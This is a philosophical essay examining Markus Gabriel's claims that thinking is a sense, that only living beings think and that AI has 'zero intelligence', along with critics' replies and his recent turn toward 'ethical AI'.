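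Gabriel did not tell Harrison what he means by "causal", and his academic work offers no obvious notion of cause that would solve the problem. In the introduction to *Sinn und Unsinn*, he writes that numbers belong to mathematical structures that are by nature not material. He also writes there that a knower is connected with a fact by a justification that makes it no accident that she is right. In *Fields of Sense* (2015), he defends pluralism about forms of knowledge, which suggests that knowing something by proof need not resemble knowing it by sight.

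These ideas suggest a reply to Benacerraf that needs no cause. The student's proof justifies her belief, although she receives no signal from the sine function. But this reply makes thinking less like seeing a doll. It also only postpones Field's question, because every proof starts from something that the student hasn't proved. Frege left a similar gap. Tyler Burge notes in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm* that Frege's main project was to help us understand our knowledge of arithmetic, but that he wrote very little about how we know its foundations.

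A wider notion of cause might help. In *I Am Not a Brain*, Gabriel counts reasons as well as physical causes among the conditions of what people do. It is a good explanation to say that the student gives up her formula because the two sides differ at 90°. But a usual test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. Gabriel no longer sees the doll if someone takes it away, but nobody can take away the fact that the sine of 180° is 0 to find out whether the student would then have thought something else. Frege could also accept the explanation, since on his view it is her *grasp* of the reason that changes her mind.

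### The naturalist critique

Jesús Zamora Bonilla (2025), in the *Argumenta Philosophica* article *Naturalizando a Markus Gabriel*, questions the theory of reality behind Gabriel's thesis. He holds that Gabriel has not sufficiently justified the claim that to exist is to appear in a field of sense. He mainly criticises *Why the World Does Not Exist* and *I Am Not a Brain*, so he does not directly address the thesis that thinking is a sense.

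Zamora Bonilla also argues that Gabriel misunderstands naturalism. On his view, higher levels of complexity *supervene* on lower ones rather than being effects of them, which means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. In Gabriel's example of Stanford's legal status, a naturalist can say that if two universes were alike in every particle, Stanford would have the same status in both, even if no physicist could work out what it was. Zamora Bonilla accuses Gabriel of confusing the reduction of things with the reduction of theories. The fact that nobody can translate law into physics is relevant only to the reduction of theories.

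This reply works well for Stanford but is less helpful with the Pythagorean theorem. The theorem is true however the particles are arranged, so it supervenes on them trivially, and this supervenience doesn't explain what the theorem is or how we know it.

*Some Objections to Markus Gabriel's New Realism* attacks the ontology from a similar direction. It argues that his pluralism leads back to relativism, and defends a naturalism that keeps reality unified. Gabriel (2016) had already argued in *Por un realismo no naturalista* that naturalism is itself metaphysics. He writes that it takes existing to mean belonging to the world, and that "world" is a vague and empty idea. But a naturalist can say that each thing we come across consists of physical parts without claiming that all things together make up one world.

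Gabriel's thesis that thinking is a sense depends less on this ontology than his presentation suggests. Frege argued, without appealing to fields of sense, that thoughts exist independently of thinkers. Someone could accept his argument and also agree with Gabriel that grasping thoughts is a kind of sensing. The ontology matters more for Gabriel's wider list of immaterial realities, such as justice and elections. It lets him treat them as real without reducing them to physics, but it doesn't explain how we come into contact with them.

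Naturalism threatens the thesis more directly. Zamora Bonilla defines it as the idea that everything real, "or at least everything that we can encounter", ultimately consists of interacting physical particles and forces. The qualification leaves room for numbers and thoughts that exist but that we never encounter. Gabriel could not accept that compromise, even if his critics granted him every field of sense he wanted, because his thesis requires that we encounter thoughts when we think.

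## Why this sense needs a living body

Gabriel's argument that thinking is a sense does not by itself rule out a machine with that sense. To exclude machines, he relies on biological externalism, his thesis about what our words for thinking refer to. He supports this thesis with a general theory of how words refer.

### An argument about words

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out that theory, semantic externalism, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so a woman on Earth and her double on the other planet might have believed the same things about what they called "water". Putnam held that their words still referred to different liquids, because each word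 referred to whatever had the same nature as the samples its speakers had learned it from. What a word refers to therefore depends on the world as well as on what speakers have in mind.

Gabriel makes the corresponding argument about thinking in "La revolución digital", one of his Argentine lectures of 2019. In outline:

1. Some words refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the cases that people first used them for.
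2. People formed words such as "thinking" and "intelligence" long before there were computers, and used them for the activities of living beings.
3. Those activities have necessary biological conditions, so the words refer essentially to something biological.
4. A system that is not alive does not meet the conditions, so it does not think.

Gabriel models his argument on the word "headache." The word for a headache varies by convention from language to language, but whatever the convention, headaches occur only in an organism whose working nervous system can produce pain. In his view, calling a computer intelligent is therefore a semantic mistake rather than a bold guess about computers. He adds that if mental words applied to anything that processes data, we could call thermometers and galaxies conscious.

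The argument also explains why the behaviour of machines doesn't convince Gabriel that they think. He traces the habit of judging minds by behaviour to René Descartes, who saw hats and coats from his window and remarked that they might cover automata. Gabriel finds the same habit in Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine's written answers could pass for a person's. If we infer other minds only from behaviour, we should also infer that a machine that behaves like us has a mind. Gabriel holds that behaviour can't show that a machine thinks, just as taste can't show that XYZ is water.

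Step 3 needs more support than Gabriel gives it. All the water that people knew in 1750 came from Earth, yet ice on Mars is water too. Water freezes, boils and dissolves salt because it is H₂O, not because it comes from Earth. Similarly, Gabriel has to show that being alive explains how the first thinkers think, not just that they were all alive. He points out that mental states have correlates in the nervous system, but he also says that we do not fully know the biological conditions in question, so it is hard to be sure that nothing lifeless could meet them.

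The word "flight" shows the difficulty. People first used it for living things such as birds, bats and insects, and later for aircraft, which really do fly. Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness* quotes even Searle, who sides with Gabriel against the idea that computers think, as saying that you don't need neurons to have consciousness, just as "you don't need feathers to fly". A flying machine needs enough power to overcome gravity. Searle doubts that running a program supplies the equivalent power for consciousness, but he does not require a living body.

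Gabriel could answer that anything that moves through the air without falling is flying, however it does so, whereas a headache has to hurt. That seems right, but it leaves open whether thinking is more like flying or having a headache. Doubt and boredom seem closer to the headache, while adding seven and five seems closer to flying. Until well into the twentieth century, people called "computers" did sums for a living, and machines now do that work.

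Putnam's other examples don't help Gabriel either. In an earlier paper, Putnam asked what we should say if cats turned out to be robots controlled from another planet. He answered that they would still be cats, and we would have discovered that cats are not animals. He also pointed out that "jade" covers two minerals. "Thinking" might likewise cover a living kind and a lifeless one.

Andreas Gardt, the president of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, put a similar objection to Gabriel by email. Even if biological externalism is correct, he wrote, machines might think in a *different* sense of the word, and a so-called superintelligence could still wipe us out. Gabriel replied that the first point reduces meaning to convention, whereas Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke had shown that reference is not simply up to us. But if reference is not up to us, the people who first spoke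 of thinking could not exclude machines just by never having encountered one. On the second point, Gabriel replied that he fears less that machines will develop interests of their own than that people will come to understand themselves on the model of machines. That may be a real danger, but it does not remove the one Gardt raised.

### The functionalist's reply

Functionalists accept that the first thinkers were alive but deny that being alive made them thinkers. They think something is a thinker because of the role its states play. The usual argument for this is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a woman's nerve cells one at a time with tiny devices that pass on exactly the same signals. She goes on talking, doing sums and recognising her friends. If she has stopped thinking by the end, it is hard to say which replacement stopped her.

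Gabriel dismisses functionalism with little argument in *Der Sinn des Denkens*, heading one part "A religion called 'functionalism'". A better reply would be that nerve cells not only pass on signals but also feed, repair themselves and keep a body alive, and that this may matter to the mind. The neuroscientist Seth develops a view of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he disputes the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. Step 3 needs a theory of this kind. To exclude machines, however, the theory must identify something that thinking requires and show that no lifeless system could have it.

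Gabriel argues differently in his chapter "Could a Robot Be Conscious?". The part headed "Why There Could Not Be Any Conscious Robots" begins with his theory of existence rather than with words. He holds that inanimate nature supplies necessary but not sufficient conditions for consciousness. A functionalist can accept this, since a heap of sand doesn't compute anything. He also treats consciousness as a feature of the relation between an animal and its environment. A robot with cameras and wheels also has an environment, so on this account it falls short because it isn't an animal. This leaves open the functionalist's question of why being an animal matters.

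Artificial life is a harder case for Gabriel than robots are. If chemists built a cell from scratch, and after long breeding its descendants had nervous systems and behaved like pigeons, they would be alive, so biological externalism would give no reason to deny that they think. But in the 2019 lecture Gabriel says that only living beings with an ecological niche many millions of years old can really think. This excludes these animals unless they count as moving into an old niche, and he gives no argument in the lecture that age matters.

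### Bodies, animals and souls

Gabriel's claim that thinking requires a living body is consistent with his claim that thoughts are not brain states, because only the thinking needs a body, not the thought. He also says that our thinking is not identical with any state of the organism. This is consistent too, because something can require a living body without being a state of it, just as a marriage requires two living people but is not a state of their bodies.

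In the Argentine lecture on the human mind and its brain, Gabriel leaves open whether we have an immortal soul, and says we do not know whether specific states of the organism are necessary for the mind or only sufficient. This conflicts with biological externalism, because a soul that went on thinking after death would be a thinker without a living body. If such a soul is a serious possibility, biological externalism is at most a conjecture.

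He is more definite that humans are not the only thinkers, and part of his first chapter is titled "Not only humans can think". The fourth chapter is titled "Warum nur Lebewesen denken" ("Why only living beings think"), but the English edition has "animals" instead of "living beings". The difference matters because Gabriel counts plants among living beings, so only the German title allows for a thinking plant. His examples of the headache and the brain stem fit the English title better.

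Other animals also raise a difficulty for his argument about words. The nervous system of an octopus evolved separately from ours, and most of its nerve cells are in its arms. If "thinking" covers humans and octopuses, it can't depend on the details of a human brain. Gabriel will say that humans and octopuses still have life in common, and a functionalist will say that they share a way of organising behaviour. Gabriel also says in the lecture that our mental vocabulary applies only to human beings, because they use it to form a picture of themselves. Pigeons don't form such a picture, so it is unclear how they can think on that account.

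### Having a problem

Gabriel's other argument, which does not depend on the history of words, starts from the definition of intelligence. He complains, on the radio and in *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI*, that AI researchers mostly avoid saying what intelligence is. On Entitled Opinions he therefore defined it for them as the capacity of a system to solve a problem in a finite amount of time. His example was the algorithm he follows every morning to make coffee (open this, fill in the water). By this measure, a system that got him his coffee faster would be more intelligent.

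Gabriel argues that a system can only solve a problem if it has one. Animals evolved under conditions that constantly give them life-and-death problems. In his view, a smartphone has no problems, so it doesn't solve any, and AI products have "zero intelligence". He says all the intelligence in AI research is in the researchers. A coffee machine may work quickly, but Gabriel is the one who wants the coffee. He made the same point in Argentina with the example of a laptop that recommends a holiday but doesn't go on one.

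He applied this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. In his view it plays neither game. *Der Sinn des Denkens* argues further that chess is a human activity that also takes place in clubs and in conversations about chess, and that anyone who says a computer plays it has reduced the game to a function. This is true of chess as a pastime, but two strangers who play online in silence are playing chess, and it would be odd to say that one of them stops if she doesn't care who wins.

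"Having a problem" can mean facing a task, or it can mean that something matters to you. The definition of intelligence requires only a task, but the conclusion about smartphones requires that something matter. A tax adviser can solve a client's problem without caring about the client. Gabriel could reply that she has to earn a living, so something is still at stake for her. But those stakes need not be related to the problem she solves, so he would still have to explain why solving it requires them.

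A functionalist might also give a machine something at stake, by building a robot that stops whatever it is doing to look for a socket when its battery runs low. Gabriel can reply that running down isn't bad *for* the robot, since someone can recharge it a year later and nothing is lost, whereas an organism that shuts down usually can't be revived. This difference holds between most machines and most organisms, but it isn't absolute, because tardigrades, animals no more than about a millimetre long, can dry out for years and revive.

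The argument from problems may be more useful for repairing Gabriel's definition of a sense. Fallible contact with a reality does not obviously require life. A smoke alarm is in contact with smoke, and it sometimes goes off because of toast. Gabriel could object that the alarm makes no mistake, because it does what its parts make it do and only the people who hear it expect a fire. Fallibility would then require someone who cares about getting things right. The blogger gsohn (2026), in *Der Irrtum gehört zur Intelligenz*, draws a similar contrast from Gabriel's work. A neural network adjusts its parameters to meet a target, while a person can realise that the target was wrong, often because somebody else points it out. If that is what fallibility involves, the smoke alarm has no sense, but it remains open whether everything that can correct its aims in this way has to be alive.

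### The map and the territory

Gabriel's Michelin map illustrates a more detailed view of what AI is. In the 2019 lecture, he says that logic is a model of how people would have to think to get reliably from true premises to true conclusions. It does not describe how they actually think, as any election campaign shows. On his view, a program is such a model running on a machine. It is useful because it simplifies thinking, as a map simplifies a landscape, but it will no more replace thinking than Google Maps will replace the Black Forest.

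Gabriel's example of a useful model is the game Connect Four. It has had a complete solution since the 1980s, and a player who knows the solution hardly needs to think to win. This supports the idea that following a procedure can replace thinking. Chess fits less well because, as Gabriel himself says, no program has a complete solution to it. A chess program has to assess positions that nobody has worked out in advance, which is much of what we call thinking when a person does it.

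Searle uses a storm to make the same point as the map comparison. Closer To Truth reports his view that even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. But someone who makes a perfect copy of a poem does have the poem. The map comparison explains Gabriel's view of thinking, but it doesn't show that thinking is like a storm rather than a poem in this respect.

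### Machines that prove theorems

AI has settled major open problems since Gabriel granted in 2018 that programs can prove theorems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

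This does not refute biological externalism, because it sets no limit on what machines can produce. Gabriel can treat the model as an instrument, like a photographic plate that records a star too faint for any eye. Nobody sees the star until an astronomer looks at the plate. On this view, the mathematicians' sense of thought made contact with the new result when they read the proof.

The result is a bigger problem for the nooscope, the idea that thinking is how we reach mathematical objects. Light from the star reached the plate, but nothing similar travels from geometry to a computer. If the model was in contact with the mathematics, contact does not require a living sense. Otherwise, a mathematical truth that people had missed for eighty years can be found without such contact, and we need a new reason to believe that human mathematicians have that contact.

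Gabriel's best reply is that the model's contact came secondhand, from the human mathematicians whose writing it learned from. This is plausible for its starting points, such as the axioms and known theorems, but it doesn't explain the step beyond them. If valid reasoning from those starting points was enough for the model, it may also be enough for a person.

### From "zero intelligence" to moral help

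Gabriel's view of what AI is good for has changed. In the introduction to *Der Sinn des Denkens*, he wrote that computers make our moral problems worse rather than solving them. In the 2019 lecture, he argued that we can't form a clear enough picture of our own moral judgement to transfer it to a program. But in a January 2026 newspaper article, he recommends an "ethical AI" that helps us solve our normative problems (Gabriel, 2026).

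The change began before 2026. DLD's *The New Ethics of AI* (2024), the page for a conference talk, reports his proposal for an AI system that would study and improve human moral thinking. It also says that AI "may not truly be intelligent like humans", which is milder than "zero intelligence", though the organisers may have chosen the wording. Gabriel still calls ChatGPT a "bullshit engine", according to gsohn, writing about the book *Sense, Nonsense, and Subjectivity*.

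Gabriel's book *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence") came out in 2026. In a March interview about it, as summarised by the German press digest Perlentaucher, he compared AI to a mirror that shows us how we are and how we could be, and called the mirror "still suboptimal". The Center for Science and Thought's *Che vuoi?*, which announces a debate at Bonn between Gabriel and the philosopher David Gunkel, explains the comparison: conversational AI picks up emotional patterns in what people write, and so becomes a "magical mirror" of their relation to their own emotions.

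Other reports present AI as more than a mirror. Bos, *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was an imbecile"), covers a three-hour debate at the phil.cologne festival in June 2026 for the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger. Its headline says that Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. The festival's text for an event about the book, phil.cologne's *Ethical Intelligence*, describes AI agents that "understand" our values. This is the semantic mistake Gabriel warned against in his 2019 lecture, although here too the word may not be his. Frank, *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, also in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, is an interview on how AI can improve our moral judgement and where its limits should lie. Its headline quotes Gabriel as saying that AI systems are so much more efficient than humans that we can't catch up.

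The commentator Jelinek, in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, writes of Gabriel's "reversal on artificial intelligence". This fairly describes his view of AI's moral usefulness, but the case that he also reversed his view on whether AI thinks is weak. A machine can be more efficient without having any intelligence, since Gabriel's coffee example already allowed that it could be faster without having a problem of its own, and a mirror doesn't think either. His January article also still treats the normative problems as *ours*. He seems to have kept the claim that AI does not think but given it much less prominence.

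The comparison of AI to a mirror is still hard to reconcile with the headline about leaving moral questions to AI. Gabriel told Harrison that there are moral facts, and he counts them among the immaterial realities, so thinking should be able to detect them. If AI only reflects our values, people still have to find out what is right. But if it can answer moral questions that we cannot, it raises the same difficulty as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, because something without a sense of thought would be finding truths that this sense was supposed to detect.
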